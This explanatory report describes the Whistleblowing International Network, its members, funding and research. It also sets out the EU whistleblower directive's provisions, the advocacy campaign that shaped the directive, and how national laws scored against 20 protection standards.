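# The Whistleblowing International Network and legal standards for protecting whistleblowers

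## What is the Whistleblowing International Network, and who belongs to it?

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to someone able to act on it. Examples are a nurse who tells a regulator about an unsafe ward and an accountant who shows a journalist evidence of fraud. Terracol (2026), who leads whistleblower protection work at the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, applies the term to contractors, interns, volunteers, suppliers and former staff as well as employees. The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN), a small charity based in Glasgow, links non-profit organisations around the world that advise and defend whistleblowers.

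Whistleblowers need defending because of retaliation, which is any harm that someone does to a person for reporting. Employers can dismiss whistleblowers, sue them, or warn other firms in the industry not to hire them. In 2025, 71% of whistleblowers who contacted Protect, a British charity that runs a free advice line, said they had suffered victimisation, dismissal, suspension or forced resignation, according to WIN's *Protect Publishes its Impact Report for 2025* (2026). People tend to call an advice line after something has gone wrong, so that share probably overstates the risk for everyone who reports. In a 2023 survey in Ireland, 50% of women and 37% of men who said they had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered for it, according to WIN's summary of the *Speak Up Report 2025*.

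A worker who finds something wrong can make an internal report to someone within the organisation, an external report to a public authority, or a public disclosure, for example through the press. Legal protection often depends on which of these the worker chooses, and the worker can't take a report back afterwards. The employer's lawyers work for the employer, and a private lawyer charges fees to someone who may be about to lose their salary. These are reasons to offer workers free, independent advice before they report anything.

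There is some evidence that outside advice helps. In the same Irish survey, Transparency International Ireland found that people were 20 per cent less likely to suffer negative consequences for raising a concern if their employer had told staff about outside advice, such as a trade union, a solicitor or TI Ireland's own Speak Up Helpline. But an employer that tells staff about outside help may also be a better employer in other ways, and this kind of survey cannot fully separate the two effects.

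### What the network does

The Whistleblowing International Network's *Guide to WIN* says that the network cannot offer whistleblowers legal advice or money, or investigate their claims, and refers them to the organisations on its membership list. The one partial exception is what WIN calls case advocacy, in which it joins a member organisation in campaigning on a case where international support or expertise could make a difference.

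WIN serves other organisations. It runs an email list and seminars for them, mentors newer groups, comments on draft laws, and maintains an online monitor of how EU countries are implementing the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. Its first conference, in Glasgow in September 2019, brought together 75 delegates from 28 countries. WIN planned to hold the next in 2022 but postponed it to 2025 because of the pandemic.

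The Whistleblowing International Network's *Annual Report and Accounts* for the year to 31 August 2024 lists the rest of a typical year's work. WIN gave evidence to a Council of Europe committee hearing on whistleblowers as human rights defenders, wrote a report on whistleblower laws for two accountancy bodies, and helped write a handbook for technology workers in the UK. The trustees also credit WIN with helping its member organisations secure the first United Nations resolution on protecting people who report corruption, which the states party to the UN's anti-corruption convention adopted in December 2023. This is WIN's own account, and it does not show how much the network influenced the governments that negotiated and adopted the resolution.

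The network's name causes some confusion because several unrelated bodies use the initials WIN and a separate group is called Whistleblowing International. World Justice Project's *Mark Worth* lists that group among the organisations that the campaigner Mark Worth founded or co-founded.

### Two founding dates

Accounts of when the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) began differ by five years. According to *Anna Myers*, a biographical note from the Centre for Free Expression at Toronto Metropolitan University, Myers, a lawyer, has led the network since 2013, and five whistleblower protection organisations founded it. WIN dates itself to 2018 but says it grew out of a small group of non-profits, some of them active since the 1980s.

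The 2013 and 2018 dates mark different events. WIN became a legal entity in 2018. It joined the Scottish charity register on 1 August that year, under the number SC048595, according to Open Charities' *Whistleblowing International Network*, and its trustees write that it was "formally established" in 2018. It was already working under its name before then. *Checkmate to Corruption*, a report by Vandekerckhove, Phillips and colleagues (2016) for the trade union federation Public Services International, lists the network as Myers's affiliation on its title page. The evidence for 2013 specifically is the Toronto note.

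Only one of the five founders is easy to identify. Transparency International Canada's *David Hutton Canadian Integrity Award Nomination* names the Federal Accountability Initiative for Reform (FAIR) as a founder. Hutton, still a WIN trustee, worked at this Canadian charity for almost a decade. Protect (then called Public Concern at Work) and the Government Accountability Project in Washington are likely candidates for two of the others. Myers worked at both before running WIN, and an early list of trustees in the Tech Worker Handbook includes people from both. This evidence is circumstantial, and the remaining two founders are still unidentified.

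### Members, Associates and the board

Organisations can belong to the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) as Members or Associates. A Member is a national non-profit that gives individual whistleblowers free legal advice, or direct access to it. WIN's *Register Interest* page requires that the advice be given within a lawyer-client relationship and that providing it be part of the organisation's mission. The advice can range from an early conversation to representation in formal proceedings. An Associate may be national or international, and supports whistleblower protection by other means, such as advocacy, research or investigation.

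Both kinds of applicant must show that they are active organisations, with non-profit registration, full-time staff, a budget and a working website. WIN charges no fee. It does not admit individuals, businesses or government bodies. An organisation can apply only if WIN invites it, which happens after they have worked together for a while, and the board then vets the application. The requirement for full-time staff presumably excludes some of the smallest groups, particularly in countries where whistleblowing work depends on volunteers, although WIN says it also helps organisations outside the network.

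Only Members vote. They nominate and elect a majority of the trustees, and the board appoints the rest. This keeps control of WIN with organisations that handle actual cases, and means that most trustees come from the groups WIN exists to serve. Associates may sit on ad hoc committees. WIN's *Associate Code of Conduct* commits participants to solidarity, to avoiding funders who would compromise their independence, and to not acting in ways that may harm one another or the network.

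Chido Onumah, a Nigerian journalist and trainer, became WIN's chair in November 2024, and Elizabeth Gardiner, the chief executive of Protect, became vice chair (*New WIN Chair & Vice Chair*, 2024). Two long-serving trustees, from Germany and the UK, stepped down the same month. The seven who remained when the board approved the 2024 accounts came from Nigeria, the UK, Canada, Ireland, Italy, Serbia and the United States. WIN describes itself as global, but most of them came from Europe and North America, and none came from Asia or Latin America. Myers runs the network as executive director, according to *New Revamp of the EU Whistleblowing Monitor*, WIN's undated announcement of a new website for tracking EU laws.

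Published counts of the network's size vary, and they do not all measure the same thing. In a September 2022 statement, the Whistleblowing International Network (2022) said it connected organisations and practitioners in over 50 countries, including 14 organisations that gave direct access to free legal advice. The trustees counted 38 organisations on five continents in the year to August 2024. An undated note from the Centre for Free Expression gives a total of over 60 Members and Associates from 33 countries, which would mean quick growth if it is the most recent figure. The 50-country figure seems to include contacts outside the formal membership, and the 14 advice-giving organisations are probably close to the number that could have qualified as voting Members at the time. If so, a fairly small group elects most of the board of a much larger network.

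### Staff and money

WIN is very small, with an income of £83,992 in the year to 31 August 2024, down 23% on the year before. It spent £78,487 that year, including £65,632 (about 84%) on staff and £338 on rent.

| Year to 31 August | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £90,719 | £138,554 |
| 2021 | £117,818 | £107,076 |
| 2022 | £107,650 | £110,402 |
| 2023 | £109,623 | £96,944 |
| 2024 | £83,992 | £78,487 |

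These figures come from Open Charities, which also lists three employees for 2024 and zero for 2022 and 2023. The zeros must be gaps in the data, since WIN's accounts include £90,221 of staff costs for 2023.

Core grants from two foundations made up 94% of WIN's receipts in 2024, with £42,093 from the Charles Leopold Mayer Foundation and £37,000 from the Joffe Charitable Trust. Fees for WIN's own work brought in another £4,567. The Mayer grant ran for one year, and the Joffe grant, £70,000 over two years, ended in February 2025. At the end of August 2024, WIN held £29,848 that it was free to spend as it chose, enough for about four and a half months at that year's rate of spending. Losing either funder without a replacement would have put staff jobs at risk within months. The trustees are unpaid.

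### What the member organisations do

Member organisations handle the individual casework, and some are far larger than the network itself. The clearest example is Protect, which began in 1993 as Public Concern at Work and has handled 50,000 cases since then, according to its *Free, confidential whistleblowing advice*. In 2025 it took on 3,589 new cases, 8% more than in 2024, and dealt with 19,654 calls and emails. Its callers range from care workers to chief executives, and 38% of whistleblowers told it that their employer had ignored their concerns. Protect also works with employers. Some 218 organisations belong to its membership programme, which lets them compare their whistleblowing arrangements with a standard Protect has written.

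The Government Accountability Project, founded in 1977, does similar work in the United States but focuses more on litigation and publicity. In 1983 it helped Rick Parks take his allegations about the clean-up after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to the federal nuclear regulator. In 1992 it represented Aldric Saucier, who had lost his job and security clearance after criticising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, highlights the organisation's use of what it calls "information matchmaking", connecting whistleblowers with outside allies who can support them.

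WIN helped the Human Rights Law Centre in Australia prepare its Whistleblower Project, which the centre described as the country's first legal service of its kind. The centre had long campaigned for stronger whistleblower laws when it joined WIN in July 2023, a month before the project was due to open. Kieran Pender, a senior lawyer at the centre, said that it had "benefited immensely" from the network's expertise in preparing the project. This is probably the best example of what WIN is for, because the centre did not have to work out from scratch how to run such a service. However, this account comes from a joint announcement, in which neither organisation had much reason to be critical.

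Organisations in the network vary in how much they focus on casework. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, founded in Germany in 2006, has an advisory service but also drafts proposals for better laws and takes an exhibition of whistleblower cases around the country. Onumah's organisation in Nigeria, the African Centre for Media & Information Literacy, promotes whistleblowing through a project called Corruption Anonymous.

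### The 2026 study of civil society organisations

According to WIN, nobody had surveyed these organisations as a group until recently. *Civil Society on the Frontlines of Whistleblowing* (Decoster, Myers and colleagues, 2026) is based on a 64-question survey answered by 50 organisations working on whistleblowing in 25 countries. Juliette Decoster and Myers wrote the study for WIN with Taymi Milán and Kate Kenny of the University of Galway, which published it on 20 May 2026. They asked how each organisation defines whistleblowing in its own language and culture, what it does, whom it works with and what difficulties it faces. The study ends with a section on how WIN could develop.

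They conclude mainly that small organisations do a disproportionate share of the work of supporting whistleblowers, and that the whole arrangement is fragile. They see isolation and vulnerability as risks where politics has become more volatile and hostile, and they recommend that whistleblowing groups join wider movements for democratic reform and accountability instead of working apart. In his foreword, Raymond Zondo, the former Chief Justice of South Africa, also concluded from the answers that whistleblowers in different countries face very similar difficulties.

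WIN's own finances make the finding of fragility plausible. Lawsuits are another source of pressure. In *SLAPPs hurt journalists and whistleblowers alike*, Radomirović (2025) draws on the experience of Pištaljka, the Serbian outlet he edits, to describe abusive claims that private parties bring to silence critics, often starting with a threatening legal letter. Defence costs can put a small organisation in trouble well before such a claim reaches a judge.

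The claim that these organisations do a disproportionate share of the work has weaker support. Establishing this would require comparing them with the trade unions, regulators, private lawyers and journalists who also deal with whistleblowers, but the study surveyed only the organisations themselves. Two of the study's four authors work for WIN, one as its director, and the recommendations directly concern WIN's future. The study is better read as the field's careful account of itself than as an outside assessment.

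## What should a whistleblower law contain, and what did WIN do to shape the EU's?

WIN and its allies judge whistleblower laws by standards that come mainly from three international sources, which differ a good deal in legal force. The UN Convention against Corruption is a binding treaty, but its Article 33 only obliges governments to consider protecting people who report corruption offences to the authorities, so a government that considers this and does nothing has arguably complied. Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7 of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, covers any threat or harm to the public interest that people learn of through work. Governments have no legal duty to follow it, as the University of Greenwich's *Three-tiered whistle-blower protection* points out, though many use it as a benchmark.

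The case law of the European Court of Human Rights binds governments. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court found that Moldova had violated the freedom of expression of a press officer who lost his job at the prosecutor general's office for leaking letters to a newspaper. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it ruled for an employee of the accountancy firm PwC whom Luxembourg's courts had fined for leaking clients' tax documents. In such cases, the court weighs factors including whether the person had another way to report, how much the public gained, how much the employer lost and whether the person acted in good faith. In *Raising the Floor* (2026), a report prepared for and with WIN, the Government Accountability Project reads the two judgments as protecting anyone who discloses information of public interest, even about national security. That reading seems too strong, because a worker can't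 know in advance how a court will weigh these factors.

### The 20 standards

*Raising the Floor* combines these sources and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive into a list of 20 standards. The numbers below come from the report.

| Subject | Standards |
|---|---|
| Whom the law protects, and from what | Helpers and associates of the whistleblower (4); people who are not employees (5); confidentiality (6); a ban on every form of retaliation (7) |
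| What people may report, and to whom | One set of rules for all subjects (1); no loopholes over audience, form or context (2); wide subject matter (3); no gagging clauses (8) |
| Proof | A fair hearing (9); reasonable belief as the test for protection (10); a reversed burden of proof (11) |
| Remedies | Full compensation (12); interim relief (13); legal costs (14) |
| Sanctions | Personal liability for those who retaliate (15) |
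| Reporting channels | Independent channels (16); acknowledgement, follow-up and feedback (17); public guidance on rights (18) |
| Review | Published statistics (19); regular review of the rules (20) |

Standard 4 exists because whistleblowers often need colleagues to help them check the evidence, and an employer that can punish those colleagues can isolate the whistleblower. Interim relief is temporary protection, such as continued pay or reinstatement, while a case is pending. Retaliation cases can take years, and without interim relief an employer gains by dragging them out. Standard 15 is about managers, who risk little personally if the worst outcome is a court reversing the dismissal.

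Standard 2 covers duty speech, the disclosures people make as part of their ordinary job, such as an auditor's findings. The Government Accountability Project argues that most sensitive information reaches managers this way, and that these disclosures prompt most retaliation. A law that protects only formal whistleblowing reports would leave these people unprotected.

The list is partly a statement of best practice and partly a test of compliance with EU law, and the two sometimes differ. Standard 1, for example, calls for one set of rules covering breaches of both EU and national law. *Raising the Floor* acknowledges that the EU had no power to require this, so a country could comply fully with the directive and still not meet the standard.

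### What the Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or the Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state had to write into national law by 17 December 2021. Governments may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive does, but they may not use it to justify cutting existing protection (Article 25).

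The EU directive's main limitation is the range of subjects it covers. Article 2 applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including public procurement, financial services, product and transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food, public health, consumer protection and data protection. It also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of competition, state aid and some corporate tax rules. A worker who reports faked safety tests on a product may well be covered, but protection for one who reports a breach of purely national law depends on whether their government chose to go further. Working conditions and workers' health and safety are a notable gap, and Article 27 requires the Commission to consider adding them. Within the listed areas, the definition of "breach" is fairly broad, since Article 5 includes conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of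 the rules.

Article 3 leaves national security to the member states. The Directive also does not change the rules on classified information, criminal procedure, lawyers' and doctors' confidentiality, or the secrecy of judges' deliberations. It therefore offers little help to an official who finds unlawful conduct in classified files.

The Directive is much more generous about whom it protects. Article 4 covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and contractors' staff, as well as former workers and job applicants. It also extends protection against retaliation to people who help with a report, to colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of it, and to companies the whistleblower owns or works for.

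To qualify for protection, a person needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the information was true at the time and that the Directive covered it (Article 6). An engineer who honestly misreads a test log is still protected, unlike one who knows the allegation is false. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that motives should be irrelevant. Early drafts had a good-faith requirement, according to the Government Accountability Project, which opposes such tests because they let an employer shift attention from the wrongdoing to the whistleblower's grudges. The Directive protects people more clearly on this point than the Strasbourg court, which still considers good faith.

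**Channels and deadlines.** Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. So must public bodies, though governments may exempt small municipalities and other public bodies with fewer than 50 workers (Article 8). Some businesses, mainly in finance, need a channel whatever their size. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that acknowledgement (Article 9). Public authorities must also acknowledge an external report within seven days, and must give feedback within three months, or six if they can justify it (Article 11). A worker may report to an authority without first telling the employer (Article 10), but governments must encourage internal reports where the organisation can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation (Article 7).

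The Directive protects workers who go public only under certain conditions (Article 15). They can do so after reporting to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, if the deadline passes without appropriate action. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because it is colluding with the wrongdoer. These exceptions are useful, but workers have to judge alone and under pressure whether one applies, and a court may later disagree.

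**Protection and penalties.** Article 19 bans all retaliation and gives 15 examples, from dismissal and blacklisting to psychiatric referrals. Article 21 protects whistleblowers from liability for disclosing information, including in defamation and trade secret cases, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. It does not excuse someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. Article 24 prevents employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights, including through agreements that would force future disputes into private arbitration. Article 23 requires governments to penalise people who retaliate, obstruct reports, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a whistleblower's identity, as well as whistleblowers who knowingly report false information.

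The Directive is vaguer about what a whistleblower gets after winning. Article 21 requires interim relief and full compensation, but "in accordance with national law", which gives governments a lot of discretion. They may also decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports and whether to offer financial or psychological support. Article 20 does require free and independent advice that is easy for the public to find, which is the service WIN's Members provide.

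### An engineer loses her job

Suppose an engineer at a company with 200 workers reports through its internal channel that colleagues signed off brake tests they never ran. Two months later, before its deadline for giving her feedback on the report, the company dismisses her for poor performance.

Under an ordinary burden of proof, she has to show that the company dismissed her because of the report. The timing helps her, but the company holds the best evidence: the managers' messages, the minutes of the meeting where they decided to dismiss her, and the appraisals of colleagues who performed no better and kept their jobs. If the court finds the company's explanation as likely as hers, she loses.

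Article 21(5) reverses this. She has to establish that she made a report the Directive protects and that she then suffered harm. A dated copy of the report, her grounds for believing it and the dismissal letter may be enough. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves otherwise, so the company loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Much then depends on what the company has to prove. Article 21(5) refers to "duly justified grounds". Recital 93, which the Government Accountability Project treats as the real test, requires the employer to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. Suppose the company went through the engineer's expense claims after she reported and found two small errors, for which its rules allow dismissal. Under a national law that accepts any "justified reason", the company could prove the errors and win,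 even though nobody would have checked her expenses if she had kept quiet. Under the recital's wording, it would have to show that the check had nothing to do with her report, perhaps by proving that it had scheduled the audit months earlier. The weaker rule gives employers a reason to look for faults as soon as someone reports.

Employers also have a legitimate worry that a poor worker could become impossible to dismiss by filing a report. Recital 44 partly addresses this by leaving employers free to take decisions that the report did not prompt, and a company can rely on written warnings it gave before the report. The case is harder if the investigation into the brake tests reveals that the engineer had faked some herself. The discovery is clearly linked to her report, but Article 21(4) would probably still let the company discipline her, because faking tests was not necessary to reveal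 the breach.

A lawyer for the company could reasonably argue that the recital does not settle the matter. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but create no obligations of their own, and a government that writes "justified reasons" into its law is staying close to the wording of the binding article. The Government Accountability Project has the better argument about the rule's purpose, but it is less certain than *Raising the Floor* suggests that the weaker wording breaches the Directive.

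### Must workers report internally first?

The campaign for an EU law grew out of a fight over the Trade Secrets Directive in 2014 and 2015. Eurocadres, a trade union organisation for professionals and managers, called a first meeting in April 2016. At the time, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, still said it had no legal basis for a whistleblower directive. The resulting alliance, WhistleblowerProtection.EU, launched that October with 48 organisations. The Greens in the European Parliament had by then published their own draft directive, and a report by the Socialist member Virginie Rozière later helped win Parliament's support, according to WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Half a decade of whistleblower directive advocacy* (2021). The Commission published its proposal in April 2018.

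*Checkmate to Corruption*, the 2016 report for Public Services International, gives a good idea of what people at WIN wanted at this stage. Anna Myers, WIN's director, and Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project each wrote part of it. Vandekerckhove and colleagues named six key provisions: the burden of proof, an independent forum, final relief, interim relief, corrective action and support services. They mainly called for the International Labour Organization to set a benchmark, so the report is better evidence of their priorities than of their lobbying in Brussels.

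When the Commission, Parliament and Council began their final negotiations at the end of January 2019, their main disagreement was over the order in which people should report, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *European whistleblowers call for a better directive* (2019). The Commission's draft required workers, with some exceptions, to use an internal channel before going to an authority. The Council, which represents national governments, kept that rule, but Parliament wanted to let workers choose.

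There is a reasonable case for requiring whistleblowers to report internally first. Managers are often closest to the problem and can fix it fastest, which matters for dangers such as a faulty brake. An organisation can correct an honest mistake before the allegation damages anyone's reputation. A firm that knows it will receive reports first may also put more effort into its reporting channel. The Directive's recitals retain some of this reasoning, describing internal reporting as the best way to reach people who can resolve a risk early.

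Martin Jefflén, then president of Eurocadres, accepted much of this but argued that "a good principle can make a disastrous law". In WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Change the whistleblower protection directive* (2019), he cited studies in which 90 to 97% of whistleblowers reported internally first. A legal requirement to do so would therefore change little in ordinary cases. It would matter most when a worker had good reason to avoid the employer, and in those cases an internal report could warn the wrongdoers and give them time to destroy evidence. The draft allowed exceptions, but the worker had to prove that one applied. Jefflén also pointed out that the draft protected reports made through the dedicated channel but not those made to a supervisor, so it was safer for workers to bypass their manager than to talk to them.

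Transparency International EU's *Making whistleblowing work for Europe*, a joint open letter supporting free choice, also argued that protecting outside reports makes employers take internal ones seriously, and that there was no evidence of harm to internal channels. That absence of evidence is weaker support than it sounds, because high rates of internal reporting don't show what people would do once outside reports became safer. But on balance the campaigners had the stronger case, because if nearly everyone already goes to the employer first, requiring them to do so would produce few extra internal reports and considerably harm the people with most to fear.

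### What the campaign won, and WIN's part in it

Campaigners won the main dispute, over whether workers must report internally first. Article 10 lets workers go directly to an authority, leaving only a duty to encourage internal reports. Eurocadres had also asked for a clause to stop governments from lowering existing protection, which became part of Article 25. Article 21 includes the reversed burden of proof and interim relief, both on the 2016 list.

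Other results were more mixed. A petition described in Eurocadres' *New petition on whistleblower protection* called for safe disclosure to journalists and a right to consult a union or civil society organisation without losing protection. The Directive attaches conditions to most public disclosures. It preserves national rules on consulting unions, and its recitals extend protection to union representatives who advise a whistleblower, but it does not explicitly include the broad right the petition demanded.

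It is also unresolved whether the Directive protects duty speech. The Government Accountability Project argues that it covers a report to one's manager because Article 5 defines internal reporting as any communication of a breach within an organisation. But Article 6 protects people who report internally "in accordance with Article 7", which is about the formal channels. Recital 62 mentions reports that people make as part of their job, but only those made to public authorities. The problem Jefflén identified in the draft may therefore remain.

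The clearest defeat was over the law's scope. According to *A Matter of Life & Death*, an article in the EU criminal law journal eucrim, Parliament had favoured a "horizontal" law covering the whole public and private sectors. The Commission proposed a law limited to listed areas of EU law, and its approach prevailed. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech compared the Directive with 23 principles of its own and found eight only partly met and four either missing or left to national governments.

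In an open letter of 7 March 2019, the Whistleblowing International Network (2019) urged the EU's justice ministers to accept Parliament's position on reporting channels. Myers addressed it to the Dutch minister by name. The letter is the most direct evidence of WIN's role in shaping the EU's law, but it does not show whether any minister changed position because of it.

Many others were pushing in the same direction as WIN. Parliament already supported free choice, and some governments had reservations about the order of reporting in January, according to the Council of the European Union. By late February, Belgium and Bulgaria had openly opposed the internal-first rule. Three days before WIN's letter, unions and NGOs were due to deliver two petitions with more than 280,000 signatures, according to WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *European whistleblowers call for a better directive*. This does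 not make WIN's work unimportant, but we cannot say that the outcome would have been different without it.

Myers may have had more influence several years earlier. According to the University of Greenwich, she led the panel that drafted the Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation, and the Directive draws on that text's principles, according to its recitals. WIN was not yet a legal entity when the panel drafted the recommendation, so the credit belongs more to Myers and the rest of the panel than to the network. The university wrote its account to demonstrate the impact of its research, and it gives much of the credit to one of its professors, Wim Vandekerckhove.

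## Do national laws in the EU meet the standards?

WIN follows the Directive's progress on the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a website it launched in June 2021 with Eurocadres and Transparency International EU, according to WhistleblowerProtection.EU. The site originally tracked transposition, the passing of national laws that carry out the Directive. WIN relaunched it in June 2026 with funding from the European Commission. WIN says the site now has a dashboard comparing each country's law with the Directive and with best practice, a timeline of enforcement, and detailed pages on seven pilot countries.

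The Commission is responsible for making governments comply with the Directive, so the website it is paying for monitors the Commission's own work. Two months before the relaunch, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reported that none of the 27 countries fully complied and criticised the Commission for taking no enforcement action over failures in the content of national laws.

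### Late laws and large fines

Nowers (2026) reports in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, an article for WIN, that only four countries met the December 2021 deadline. All 27 member states now have a law. Estonia's, one of the last, took effect in September 2024. The Commission took six countries to the Court of Justice of the EU over the delays, and the Court fined all six.

The Court of Justice of the EU fined Poland first, in April 2024. Poland had to pay €7 million plus €40,000 for each further day of delay in implementing the whistleblowing directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*. The Court's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) announced penalties for five more countries. Germany had to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 and Luxembourg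 €375,000, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties for Failing to Transpose*. Estonia also faced €1,500 a day if it had still not fully implemented the directive.

Without the daily penalties, these fines come to about €45.9 million. Nowers gives a total of just over €3.8 million, but the five fines from 2025 alone add up to €38.9 million, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

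The Court of Justice of the EU imposed the fines for delay, so they are a poor measure of how good each law is. In the Polish judgment, *Case C-147/23* (2024), the Court also considered how much the country could afford. Differences in ability to pay probably explain much of why Germany's fine was 90 times Luxembourg's.

### How the countries scored

*Raising the Floor*, which the Government Accountability Project and WIN published in April 2026, is the most detailed comparison of what the laws contain. It compares the laws in force in all 27 EU countries on 31 December 2025 with the 20 standards. A country received one point for each standard that its law substantially met, half a point if the law had material gaps, and nothing if the protection was missing or worked in a way that defeated its purpose. The maximum score is 20.

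The average score was 14.2. Cyprus and Romania scored highest with 18, followed by Belgium and Bulgaria with 17. Germany scored lowest with 10, just behind Denmark with 10.5. The researchers found no consistent pattern by region, politics or date of joining the EU.

They also calculated a "net compliance" figure for each standard by adding up all the countries' points and dividing by 27. For example, 24 countries received full marks for protecting people who are not employees and three received half marks, which makes 25.5 points out of 27, or 94.4%. Net compliance is different from the share of countries that fully comply. The figure for full compensation is 50%, but only seven countries received full marks.

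| Standard | Full marks | Half marks | Zero | Net compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are not employees (5) | 24 | 3 | 0 | 94.4% |
| Ban on every form of retaliation (7) | 24 | 1 | 2 | 90.7% |
| No gagging clauses (8) | 22 | 4 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Legal costs (14) | 13 | 6 | 8 | 59.3% |
| Interim relief (13) | 13 | 4 | 10 | 55.6% |
| Full compensation (12) | 7 | 13 | 7 | 50.0% |
| Reversed burden of proof (11) | 9 | 4 | 14 | 40.7% |
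| No loopholes over audience, form or context (2) | 2 | 11 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Duty speech (part of standard 2) | 2 | 4 | 21 | 14.8% |

Countries' laws do well on whom they protect and what employers may not do to whistleblowers, but much worse on what happens once a whistleblower goes to court. One likely reason is that the Directive gives a precise list of who qualifies for protection, which governments can copy, but leaves remedies largely to national law. Several countries rely on their general labour or civil codes for these.

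The weak standards would matter most to the engineer who lost her job after reporting faked brake tests. In several countries, her employer would face only the weaker "justified reason" test. In the ten countries that scored zero for interim relief, she might go without a salary for years. The Government Accountability Project also lists Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain as having restrictive time limits. Some national rules end protection after two years or when the investigation closes, so an employer could wait until then to retaliate.

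Some national laws also limit the right to go straight to an authority, which was the campaigners' main victory in 2019. Nine countries, including Ireland, Italy and Sweden, require workers to report internally first or set a higher threshold for external reports. In Austria, Bulgaria, Latvia, Poland and Belgium's public sector, protection starts only when the worker submits a formal report. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Workers in these places have no clear protection while they check their facts or seek advice, which is when WIN's Members would most like to hear from them.

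Some governments have gone further than the Directive requires. Latvia gives whistleblowers a right to temporary protection during court proceedings. A Bulgarian authority can suspend alleged retaliation while a case is pending, and French courts can award whistleblowers living expenses. These examples make it harder for other governments to argue that stronger remedies are impractical.

### Did the Directive improve the laws?

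In 2018, only 13 of the 27 countries had comprehensive whistleblower laws. The highest score that year was 16, and six countries scored below 5. *Raising the Floor* gives the lowest score as 1 in one place and 2 in another. By the end of 2025, no country scored below 10.

The comparison is inexact because the Government Accountability Project adapted the standards to the Directive for the new study, although it describes the 2018 standards as the same 20. Small changes in a country's score may therefore not reflect any change in its law. But new wording is very unlikely to explain a rise from below 5 to at least 10, and countries that previously had only scattered rules now have a general law. The Directive very probably caused most of this improvement, since it obliged governments to act.

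The Directive itself scored 16.5 in the earlier study, according to Nowers, tied for first place with Australia and the United States. The average national score is 14.2, so many governments seem to have fallen short of the law they were supposed to implement.

### How reliable is the ranking?

Giving every standard the same weight affects the ranking considerably. Romania shares first place because full marks for publishing statistics offset its zero for the burden of proof, which the Government Accountability Project itself describes as of "unsurpassed significance" for a fair chance of justice.

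Germany's poor result is fairly robust, but the order of many other countries depends on which standards are counted. Bulgaria comes first, with full marks, if we count only the four standards that matter most once a whistleblower sues: burden of proof, compensation, interim relief and legal costs. Lithuania rises from 20th place to joint second, and Ireland falls from joint fifth to joint 18th. Germany remains last, now tied with Finland, Luxembourg and Portugal on zero points.

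The study also has internal inconsistencies. Slovakia and Sweden received full marks for interim relief, but an annexe lists both among the countries where it is missing or limited. Romania and Slovakia are the only countries with full marks for standard 2, which includes duty speech, but the same annexe lists them among 25 countries that do not protect duty speech properly. With a half mark on that standard, Romania would no longer share first place.

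Some of the low scores for the burden of proof are also open to dispute, because they are based on the stricter test in the recital rather than the wording of Article 21.

The four main authors, including WIN's director, Anna Myers, work for organisations that campaign for stronger laws, and an anonymous donor paid for the study. They thank outside experts for reviewing 15 of the country assessments, but name none for Germany or Romania. Hungary's reviewer is also affiliated with the Government Accountability Project. In the study's favour, the authors published every country's mark on every standard, along with 27 country reports, so governments can identify exactly which marks they dispute.

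The most important limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that they assessed how the laws are designed but not how cases turn out. A country with a high score may still have slow courts or an authority that never fines anyone.

### Evidence from practice

Transparency International tried to fill this gap in 2026 with a study that drew on court cases, the work of national authorities and 19 national experts. According to its *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, the study concluded that every EU country was failing to protect whistleblowers adequately. In Nowers's summary, courts and employers rarely reinstate whistleblowers, and compensation is often slow, capped or hard to obtain. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, but authorities seldom impose them, and when they do, they usually choose amounts near the lower end.

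Transparency International found that many laws repeat the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden actually moves to the employer. This supports the low scores in *Raising the Floor*, but the confirmation is not fully independent because, as Nowers acknowledges, many of the same national experts worked on both studies. Nowers herself reviewed the Irish assessment in *Raising the Floor*.

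The European Commission's July 2024 report is a better check because the Commission, unlike a campaign group, had little reason to exaggerate the Directive's failures. According to Nowers, the report found that every country had transposed the main provisions, but that the quality of transposition fell short in several critical areas. The report is only 11 pages long, so it is much less useful for comparing countries.

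A research project called VoiceGuard interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six countries. It described many internal channels as "compliance theatre", in which reports disappear without a response. Employers often retaliated by isolating or discrediting the person, and rarely by simply dismissing them. Isolation and discrediting are harder to challenge under employment laws that focus on dismissal. Some whistleblowers lost money even when they won their cases, because courts capped the legal costs they could recover below what lawyers charge.

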